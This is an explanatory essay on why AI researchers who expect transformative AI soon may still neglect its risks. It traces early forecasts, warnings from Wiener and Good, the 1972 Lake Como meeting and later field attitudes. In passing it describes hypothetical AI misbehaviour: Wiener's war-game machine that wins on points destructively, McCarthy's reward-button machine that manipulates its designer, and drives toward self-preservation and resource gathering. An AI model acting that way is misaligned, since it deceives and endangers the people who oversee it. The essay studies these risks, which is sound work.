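# Why researchers who expect transformative AI soon may still neglect its risks

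## What does it mean to expect transformative AI and neglect its risks?

When artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the 1950s, many people expected machines to match human intelligence within about twenty years. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) observed that the field's founders believed human-level machines were close, yet for the most part never considered that building them might be dangerous. They "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought—to any safety concern", he wrote, and he found this astonishing even by the modest standards of technology assessment at the time.

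The AI pioneers pictured a machine as clever as a person but mostly did not ask what would come after it. Bostrom suggests, half in jest, that imagining even that much had exhausted their imaginations. A machine that can do everything people do can also do AI research, so it could help design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The mathematician I. J. Good spelled this out in 1965, but he was an exception. Someone who doesn't follow this reasoning will miss much of the case for worrying about machines that nobody can control. That can't fully explain why people neglect the risks, though, because a machine merely as capable as a person could do plenty of harm in the wrong hands.

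Researchers now often discuss such expectations using the term "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term can include both human-level and superhuman AI, since either would presumably have effects on that scale. Readers can easily overlook the comparison, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Estimates by the economist Robin Hanson, cited by Bostrom, illustrate the scale. The world economy took about 909 years to double in farming societies and takes about 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar magnitude would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. One can use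 the term without accepting that extrapolation, but it shows how much larger a change "transformative" implies than "very useful".

Capability optimism is the belief that AI will become very powerful soon, whether the consequences are good or bad, so a capability optimist may be terrified. Risk neglect means giving a serious possible harm less inquiry or action than one's own beliefs about AI would call for. Because the standard is the person's own beliefs, an observer can diagnose neglect without first settling how dangerous AI is. A researcher who examines the danger carefully and reaches the wrong conclusion is mistaken, not neglectful.

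Capability optimism and risk neglect ought to be hard to combine. The sooner people expect transformative AI, the less time they should think remains to prepare, and the more powerful they expect it to be, the more damage they should expect a failure to do. People who think AI is far off have an excuse for waiting. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, describes having once relied on it in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. Capability optimists don't have this excuse, and it may not be good enough even for people who expect a long wait. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) argued that keeping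 highly intelligent systems safe is hard enough to justify serious research even with decades to go. If so, the case for that research is stronger for anyone who expects to have only a few years.

The risks include very different kinds of harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Misuse means people deliberately using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Accidents happen when a system fails at its task, for instance by inventing facts or writing faulty code, and they get worse when the system acts by itself and nobody can step in quickly. Social harm can occur without any single failure, as when widespread use of AI destroys jobs or weakens people's ability to make their own decisions. *An Approach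 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly distinguishes misuse, misalignment (roughly, AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks.

It matters which harm someone is accused of neglecting, partly because the evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists criminal misuse, false information and disruption of critical systems as areas where AI has already caused real damage, but says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. So there is the most room for honest disagreement about the most serious harms. A researcher can also attend to one harm and neglect another. In the years before 2023, Bengio worked on discrimination by AI systems, favored a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and helped bring about a declaration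 on responsible AI, all while "somehow looking the other way" on catastrophic outcomes.

### Five states that look alike from outside

Suppose a researcher predicts human-level AI within a few years, works full-time on making models more capable, and has never written about the dangers. At least five states of mind are consistent with this behavior.

| State | What lies behind the record | Observation that would identify it |
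|---|---|---|
| Never having met the argument | The researcher has not come across a serious case for the danger | Asked why capable AI might be hard to control, the researcher has no answer, or describes a film |
| Considered dismissal | The researcher examined the case and judged the risk to be low | The researcher can state the argument fairly, point to the step that fails and say what evidence would reopen the question |
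| Belief without action | The researcher thinks that the risk is serious | The researcher puts a substantial probability on catastrophe but makes the same choices as someone who puts it at zero |
| Delegation | The researcher thinks that other people are dealing with it | The researcher points to particular people or teams as responsible and leaves the matter with them |
| Private worry kept silent | The researcher is worried and does not say so | The researcher says more in anonymous surveys, private letters or after leaving a job than in public |

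More AI experts are unfamiliar with the argument than an outsider might guess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 63% of 111 surveyed AI experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the claim that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Knowing the term is an imperfect test of knowing the idea, though, since about half of the same experts agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Whether ignorance counts as neglect depends on what else the person believes. Nobody can weigh an argument they have never heard, but someone who expects machines to rival people within five years has an unusually good reason to look for one.

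Dismissing a risk after considering it is disagreement rather than neglect, and the literature has clear examples. Bostrom argued that a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it outstripped everyone else. Hanson replied, in a passage that Brundage quotes, that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no plausible way for one project to race far ahead of the world. Katja Grace questioned a different step. Bostrom had treated the growth of intelligence as effort divided by difficulty, which suggests a surge once AI systems supply the effort themselves. Grace used technology funding as a proxy for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that it strongly affects the rate of progress. Both objections are specific enough that evidence could count against them. However, neither rules out misuse or accidents, and someone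 with a good answer to one danger may have no answer to the others.

Having a counterargument is also limited evidence that someone dismissed a risk after careful thought, because a person can use a sound objection as a reason to stop thinking. In 2015 Bengio made a reasonable argument that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, so computers could become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, and never become superintelligent. Eight years later, he wrote that he had not been paying enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI, though he may have overstated this a little, since people who change their minds tend to be hard on their former selves. Because a sound objection can coexist with inattention, the test in the table is what evidence would reopen the question.

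His essay also gives an example of delegation. He thought it good that some people studied AI safety and was "quite content to continue" with his own research. Dividing labor this way is normal in science, but it becomes neglect when the person delegating has no idea whether the specialists have enough staff, what they have found, or whether anyone would act on bad news from them. Neglect is easier for outsiders to recognize when someone believes in the risk but doesn't act on that belief, provided they could have done something else. A junior engineer who thinks the risk is grave and carries on may have few options, while the head of a laboratory has many.

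Private worry is the hardest of the five to observe. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the arguments people make for and against AI risk. On the pessimistic side, it attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial delay safety efforts, including the claim that researchers engage in motivated cognition, self-censorship or denial because the risks unsettle them. This is weak evidence because the speakers already think the danger is real and are explaining why others don't. The claim also groups self-censorship with motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one has a stake in. These should be separated, because a researcher who censors herself knows she is worried, while one who has talked himself out of the worry would sincerely report no concern even in an anonymous survey.

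Bengio's case does not quite fit Bostrom's puzzle, because he did not expect human-level AI soon during the years when he neglected its risks. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, his estimate fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Within months he had begun reading more about safety and had signed an open letter calling for caution. His concern came with the shorter timeline, as one would expect of anyone who connects the two. The puzzle is why other people do not change their behavior when their timelines shorten.

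### What neglect would mean for one researcher

Take a researcher who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and gives catastrophe a 5% chance if it does arrive. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both happen:

0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025

That is 2.5%, or one chance in forty, of a catastrophe from transformative AI in that period. (This is slightly loose, since AI that arrives in year five might do its damage in year six. The figure also leaves out any disaster that weaker AI might cause.)

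A colleague might accept the same 5% but see only a 5% chance of transformative AI within five years, which implies a risk of 0.25%. The capability optimist's implied risk over those five years is ten times as high, even though the two agree about how dangerous the technology would be. The gap narrows over a longer period, because the colleague may expect the same AI to arrive later.

How much attention a 2.5% chance of catastrophe deserves depends on how many people it would kill and whether anyone can reduce the risk. Suppose it would kill a tenth of the roughly eight billion people alive. The expected loss is then 2.5% of 800 million, or 20 million lives. If safety work could bring the 5% down to 4%, the overall chance would fall from 2.5% to 2%, saving an expected 4 million lives. These inputs are invented for illustration, but even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, saving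 40,000 lives would justify a lot of work. One researcher would contribute only a small part of that reduction, which is a fair reason for one person to do less, but each of their colleagues has the same reason.

The researcher would be neglecting the risk if they had no particular basis for the 5% and had never tried to find out whether it should be 0.5% or 30%. So would someone who helps to build a powerful system without knowing, or asking, which test results would stop its release. Perhaps the most telling sign would be choosing an employer and holding on to shares because of the 50%, while living as though the 5% were zero. Someone who does this can't claim that forecasts are too speculative to act on, because they are already acting on one.

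The researcher could stay in the job without neglecting the risk. They might have concluded that the benefits of the technology outweigh one chance in forty, or that a careful person in the post is better than a careless one. These may be poor reasons, and most of the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it, but a person who gives them has at least considered the risk. Studying the risk and arriving at a much lower figure would not be neglect either. If honest study reduced the 5% to 0.01%, the implied risk would be one in 20,000, and working on something else would be consistent with that estimate.

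Two people who assign the same probability to an outcome can reasonably disagree about how to act on it. Bengio recalls the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. A scientist needs Fermi's kind of caution before announcing a result, but a decision-maker needs Szilard's when being wrong could be disastrous. A researcher trained only in Fermi's kind could treat 2.5% as too uncertain to mention and believe that this was the responsible choice.

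### Three explanations

Incentives are the most familiar explanation for why people who expect transformative AI might neglect its risks. Money, reputation and rivalry between companies all reward speed, and Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. Self-respect also gives people a reason to discount the risks. Bengio, writing alone, describes how painful it is to suspect that one's life's work may be destructive, and how readily people turn to reassuring arguments instead. If incentives explain most of the neglect, many people should worry silently or fail to act on their beliefs, and people should become more outspoken once they have less to lose.

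A second possibility is that researchers overlook the risks because the subject falls outside their discipline. AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments before drawing conclusions, and nobody can run one on a machine that does not exist yet. Reasoning about such machines looks more like social science or philosophy, so AI researchers may leave it to other fields. If so, many of them would never have encountered the argument about risk, and concern would vary more with training than with pay.

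Or researchers may accept the argument but regard the risk as outside their job, because they assume that the safety team, management, or the government will handle it. If so, we should expect a lot of delegation, especially in large organizations that divide work finely. We should also expect the same researchers to act if someone put them in charge of the problem.

The three can operate together, since a company that rewards speed may also define jobs narrowly. Cases where one is absent are more informative. It is hard to explain by money why a tenured professor with no shares and no rivals still ignores the danger, or by disciplinary ignorance why an engineer who knows the safety literature well ships the system anyway.

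## What did the first AI researchers expect, and what did they say about danger?

When Bostrom complains about the founders of AI, he assumes that they expected human-level machines soon. The evidence for this is patchier than the famous quotations make it seem. Muehlhauser (2016) read many early forecasts in their original context and concluded that optimism peaked between 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave the field its name, and about 1973. But the vast majority of early publications contained no dated forecasts, and he suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less motive to say so in print. The surviving forecasts may therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was, though the people who made them were among its leaders.

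### How soon they expected it

The best-known forecasts come from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a talk Herbert Simon gave at a banquet of operations researchers in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the main passages. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Most theories in psychology would by then be computer programs or qualitative statements. He added that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that last prediction, and he warned that there were still very few successful programs of the relevant kind.

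A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. But Simon had meant his predictions seriously. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune* magazine, reported that he still stood by them three years before they were due.

Simon's other famous forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the surrounding passage is much more modest. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, in operating machines such as earth-movers, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. The doubt is reasonable, but people would have a comparative advantage even if machines were better at everything,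 because it depends only on where the machines' lead is smallest. So Simon wasn't withdrawing the technical forecast. The passage shows that he had thought through its consequences for who would do which job, and that he expected people to spend more of their time maintaining the system that did the work.

Marvin Minsky of MIT was about as optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon's group agreed. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Between those two statements he told *Fortune*'s readers, apparently not as a warning, that intelligent problem-solving machines would quite possibly dominate the era about to begin.

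I. J. Good, the mathematician who described machines designing better machines, kept changing his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. (The guess was conditional on someone building it within a century, which he thought more likely than not.) In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not arrive before 2000. In 1970 he predicted 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date. That revision was reasonable for someone paying attention to slow progress, but even the last forecast was for a machine within a working lifetime.

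Historians should probably stop using the period's most dramatic forecast, which comes from a November 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, and that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months after it reached genius level. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the robot's name, and thought it could explore the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The same article attributed to Minsky the much-repeated remark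 that machines in control might keep people as pets. It is poor evidence that he expected human-level AI by 1978 or that he worried about it.

Some of Minsky's colleagues expected much less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that people often discussed what to do if machines became smarter than their makers and started to take over. He thought this problem was a long way off, if it ever arose. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky and John McCarthy, who later ran Stanford's AI laboratory, tried and failed to make John Pierce of Bell Labs more optimistic.

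The earliest known survey, from 1972, suggests that optimists were a minority by then. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers to show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (figures rounded). Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. Bostrom describes a field that expected success in about twenty years. That description fits Simon, Minsky and Good in the 1960s fairly well, but only about a quarter of the people surveyed in 1972.

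### Who raised the danger

In radio talks in 1951, before the field had a name, Alan Turing considered what would happen if machines came to think better than people. *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay on modern fears of AI, quotes his conclusion that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing called the prospect remote, though "not astronomically remote", and thought it would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. He saw the danger clearly without expecting it soon, the reverse of the attitude that puzzled Bostrom.

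The fullest early warning came from the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed a view he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine must always remain under its maker's control because nothing can come out of it that nobody put in. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

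Wiener also allowed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but said they might not manage it until long after the machine had finished its task. In the same way, a car may already have hit a wall by the time the driver sees it and brakes. A machine can therefore escape control without being smarter than anyone, because its operators learn too late that they should switch it off.

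Wiener also warned that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by filling warehouses with bottles that nobody would buy. His graver example was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war. No one could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Anyone using a machine that acts too fast to interrupt, he wrote, "had better be quite sure" that it has the purpose they really want. Researchers today would call this problem misalignment. Wiener saw it by thinking about a checkers program, without forecasting human-level AI. He declined to predict even when a machine would play master chess, though friends in the field had told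 him 10 to 25 years.

Good is the one prominent figure who combined short timelines with an explicit worry about control. He wrote in his 1965 article that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But the condition takes up only part of one sentence. Powell (2023) notes in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that Good mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant alongside "other ethical problems" in a paper that was mainly about how to build the machine.

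Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, worried about harms that did not require machines to become superhuman. In 1972 he argued that human questions needed human answers, and that people should watch the side effects of computing, including its effect on how they saw themselves. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he condemned AI researchers for failing to question what their work was doing to humanity. He also had much less faith in the research program than his colleagues did. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, accused him of "demagogy".

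The people who warned about AI were mostly not the ones who predicted it would come soon, and only Good clearly did both. Turing thought in terms of centuries, Wiener would not give a date, and Weizenbaum doubted the whole enterprise. Simon and Minsky made the bold predictions.

### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer wrote. Anyone who disagreed, in his view, would have to believe in magic, or believe that human will is an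 illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel was right in the sense that his program's instructions and its experience of play determined everything it did. But he could not have listed its moves in advance, and it beat him. Michie (1973) wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that the program's superiority to its author had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

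Samuel's reply also mostly misses Wiener's argument. The genies in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they carry out a wish exactly as it was worded, and the bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. Samuel concedes a good deal when he mentions subsidiary intentions, because a program may derive from its instructions an intermediate goal that its programmer would have forbidden. McCarthy described such a case in a 1972 letter to Michie, preserved in SAILDART (1972), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. If a machine is programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer may be easier than pleasing him. The machine would then be manipulating a person even though it had not malfunctioned and was pursuing the goal its programmer gave it.

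Samuel's last step couldn't have reassured every optimist either. Newell and Simon argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. They didn't think people had the kind of free will Samuel was relying on, so they could hardly have thought a machine was safe because it lacked it.

Samuel gave *Fortune* a better argument in 1964. He thought programmers must understand intelligence well enough to write instructions for it before they could make a machine intelligent, so their ability to control the machine would grow along with its abilities. This was a reasonable expectation if AI consisted of rules that people wrote down. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that learned by strengthening its own connections. In theory, such a machine might act independently of people, but he thought the chance of anyone building one was about the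 same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Researchers later turned from written rules to neural networks, which learn in roughly that way. They have built very capable systems without first gaining the understanding Samuel thought they would need.

Samuel was wrong about how the field would develop, but he didn't neglect its risks. He explained in print why he rejected the case for danger and identified the kind of machine that might prove him wrong, though he considered Wiener's weakest point more carefully than his strongest. He also grew more certain over time, declaring in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

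In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession". Samuel also explained that Wiener had been relaxed in 1952 partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited, and that those limits had since fallen away. That change was arguably a good reason for Wiener to become less relaxed.

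### What AI researchers said in 1972

In June 1972, ten men, nearly all of them from AI research, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Michie had persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to host them. Powell's account of the meeting, reconstructed from archives, shows that they discussed several dangers: loss of control over systems too complex to understand, loss of freedom as machines took over decisions, AI as an aid to "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. Michie's later summary in *Nature* also mentioned possible countermeasures, such as auditing procedures for computer programs and research on programs that could explain other programs.

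The group then concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and it did not commit anyone to further work. When Michie proposed a two-year study to follow up, the one participant from outside the field told him that the others showed little support for it. He tried to organize another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976 and failed each time.

McCarthy had argued for waiting in his letter to Michie two months before the conference, which he doubted was worth holding. He thought that human-level AI might take five hundred years or only five, and he expected a machine that equaled a person to become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer. He thought machines were unlikely to want freedom or power, since someone would have to go to the trouble of programming those desires into them. A system that improved itself in ways nobody understood might be dangerous,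 he wrote, but existing attempts were "too primitive to be dangerous". He thought policy could wait until researchers knew more, and that one of the first things to ask an intelligent system would be what policy to adopt.

He went further in a memo the following year, SAILDART's *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that people would be able to keep AI from getting out of hand, but that there was little they could or should do about it yet, because the methods would have to come from a better understanding of intelligence.

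McCarthy's argument is serious, and in 1972 much of it was probably correct. Safety research on the programs of the time might well have taught nobody anything useful about the systems of fifty years later. But the argument is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's range of dates. If AI might be five years away, waiting until researchers understand it well enough to produce it could leave almost no time to make it safe. Asking the machine for advice also works only if the machine is already trustworthy, which is in doubt.

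The 1972 survey gives some idea of what less prominent researchers thought. Besides the question about dates, it included one about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Michie's *Nature* article confirms that about half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

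Close to half the researchers who answered saw a substantial risk or worse, at a time when very few people in the field were writing about one. But the result is weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said almost nothing about his methods. He also did not report how many people answered the takeover question, and "ultimate" could mean in a thousand years. The most important omission is that he did not report how answers to the two questions were related, so we can't tell whether the 27% who expected human-level machines within 20 years were the ones who called the risk negligible.

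### Why the optimists said so little

The optimists may have privately doubted their own predicted dates, which would have given them less reason to plan for safety. Minsky later said that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, and by then the field's disappointments had given him reason to remember being cautious. There is better evidence from the 1960s that the optimists believed their forecasts. Simon reaffirmed his in 1964, when he could have let them drop. Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Private doubt might therefore explain some of the silence about danger after 1970, but little of it before then.

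McCarthy's explanation was that there was nothing concrete to study. That is a good reason for having done little work on safety, since researchers couldn't run experiments on controlling superhuman machines and had enough trouble getting the robot Shakey to push boxes around. But it is a poor reason for not having thought about safety. Wiener had found something to study in a checkers program, McCarthy himself worked out the reward-button problem from systems he considered primitive, and the participants at Villa Serbelloni named research that someone could have started.

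It is hard to say how many pioneers shared Samuel's confidence that programs do only what people tell them. McCarthy was more careful, holding that machines would not want power unless someone built that desire into them. A belief like this would calm fears of a robot rebellion, but it doesn't rule out a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal, or people who use AI to oppress others. McCarthy himself thought the main danger was its use by "the bad guys".

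The remaining explanation is enthusiasm. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, since people rarely write down that they were too excited to think about something. But it explains why researchers were readier to predict AI's benefits than to consider its dangers, which the other explanations don't. Powell shows that the men at Villa Serbelloni were comfortable forecasting that AI would help artists and composers and make an overwhelming contribution to science. McCarthy was sure that AI would help people choose better policies. Yet the argument that it was too early to do anything about the dangers, because the machines did not exist, applies equally to counting on those machines for advice.

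Powell also suspects a less innocent motive, which is worry about funding. Michie first proposed a meeting entirely about threats, called "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". Its scope widened to include benefits while James Lighthill was preparing a critical review of AI for the British government, which endangered Michie's funding. The timing suggests a connection, but Powell has no document in which Michie gives this reason. Worry about money in 1972 also can't explain why Simon did not discuss danger in 1957.

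No single cause is likely to explain why early researchers neglected the risks, but enthusiasm and the lack of anything to test seem to explain more than private doubt does. A researcher who is excited about a machine and can't yet see it misbehave also has little reason to become less excited.

Bostrom's generalization holds only in a narrower form. It fits Simon and Minsky in the late 1950s and 1960s, who in their known forecasts said a great deal about what machines would do and almost nothing about how anyone would control them. Muehlhauser was searching for dates rather than warnings, so he may have missed a few warnings. The generalization does not fit Good, who raised the problem of control in the same article as his forecast, or Samuel, who thought about the danger and dismissed it. By 1972 it is wrong to say that the pioneers gave safety no lip service, since a group of them had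 discussed it during a week at Lake Como, though they did not start any of the research they had said might help.

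## How did talk of danger become unrespectable in machine learning?

The men who met at Lake Como in 1972 could talk about machines taking over with little embarrassment, because human-level AI was still their field's stated aim. Over the next twenty years, most AI researchers stopped stating that aim. McCarthy (2004) recalled that all the early workers had aimed at human-level intelligence, and that AI as an industrial technology "with limited goals came along in the 1970s". *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described the same change, from programs meant to solve problems in general to programs that did one specialized job well.

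This changed what researchers had reason to worry about. Most arguments about losing control of AI begin with a machine that has broad abilities. Someone writing a program to schedule deliveries has little occasion to ask what it would do if it were cleverer than its operators. (Wiener managed something similar with a checkers program, but few people followed him.)

### Why researchers stopped mentioning human-level AI

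Money explains some of the retreat. McCarthy linked the narrower work to short-term payoff, and a program that does one job is easier to sell than a theory of intelligence. The early forecasts had also failed, and a second round of disappointment followed in the late 1980s. *Between the Booms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the collapse of the market for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Companies went on building similar software but called it "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999. In 1991 Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more".

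The most direct evidence of embarrassment comes from Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field. Bostrom quotes him complaining that concern for "respectability" had a stultifying effect on some researchers and pushed them toward programs that merely aid human thought. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) noted that the idea of a technological "singularity" had "provoked much derision". He himself expected human-level AI within the century. Yet he gave only a paragraph, near the end of a book of more than 600 pages, to Stephen Omohundro's argument that capable AI systems would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, even though he called the concern valid.

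Another reason machine learning researchers avoided the subject was their separation from the rest of AI. AI textbooks had dropped neural networks by the 1980s, and the researchers who revived the technique worked largely outside the leading AI departments. Haigh reports that they preferred labels such as "machine learning", partly because of the stigma attached to "artificial intelligence" and partly because a rival school dominated the AI societies. Michael Wooldridge invited machine learning specialists onto the program committee of the main European AI conference when he chaired it in 2011, but few were interested. So the community that went on to build today's systems had limited contact with the one in which Good and McCarthy had written about controlling intelligent machines. Its members could easily come to find the subject embarrassing without having encountered the arguments about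 it.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The field did examine the question once in this period. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. He chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. Under its charter, which AAAI published, the panel was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

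In their summary, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that panelists shared "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI's influence on the world. The panelists were skeptical of an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, which the summary presents mainly as worries of lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. The subgroup on these questions advised telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The summary itself offers little explanation for that comfort beyond remarking that AI scientists found their own progress somewhat disappointing.

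The panel's response was closer to considered dismissal than to neglect. The panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and some wanted research to define it better. The panel also agreed that more work on verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. The membership list in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who became two of the best-known skeptics of the following decade. Both must have known something about the subject, though they may have spent the study discussing privacy or legal liability.

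Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, was franker about the mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later. He recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist. Those are reasons to check a warning carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Nor did the warnings come entirely from outside, since Good had worked with Turing and Omohundro was an AI researcher. By the time of the slides, Selman thought a good fraction of the field had changed its mind, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear.

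*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed loss of control among 18 topics for a long-running program at Stanford, and asked what research might make it less likely. Under another heading, it asked how public anxiety about loss of control might slow or shut down valuable research. Both questions are fair, but a researcher who sees public fear as a threat to the field has a reason not to discuss frightening possibilities publicly.

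### How the field received Bostrom and Russell

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared the next year. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, was entering machine learning at the time and published his recollections in 2026. His account is that of one participant who was already worried and felt that his colleagues were dismissing him.

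Krueger remembers colleagues dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy". They could not say that about Russell, so in Krueger's circle they wrote him off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", a label for the research that prevailed before machine learning's rise in the 1990s. This was unfair. Haigh credits Russell's textbook with helping to establish the probabilistic methods that displaced the old approach, and its first edition included a chapter on neural networks. The school of AI a critic trained in also has no bearing on whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous.

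Ng compared worrying about the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Unlike the labels, this is an argument that the danger is so remote that work on it now would be wasted. Researchers who expect transformative AI soon can't consistently use this argument, because it depends on the danger being far off.

Krueger writes that by about 2016, politeness had mostly replaced the mockery. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and describe a project on computer vision. Krueger felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025), Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, describes the attitude from the academics' side, comparing it to the suspicion people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to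 their religion". Her description is similar enough to Krueger's to make his more believable.

Etzioni took the argument to the public in 2016, in an article published under a headline stating that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% had chosen "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity.

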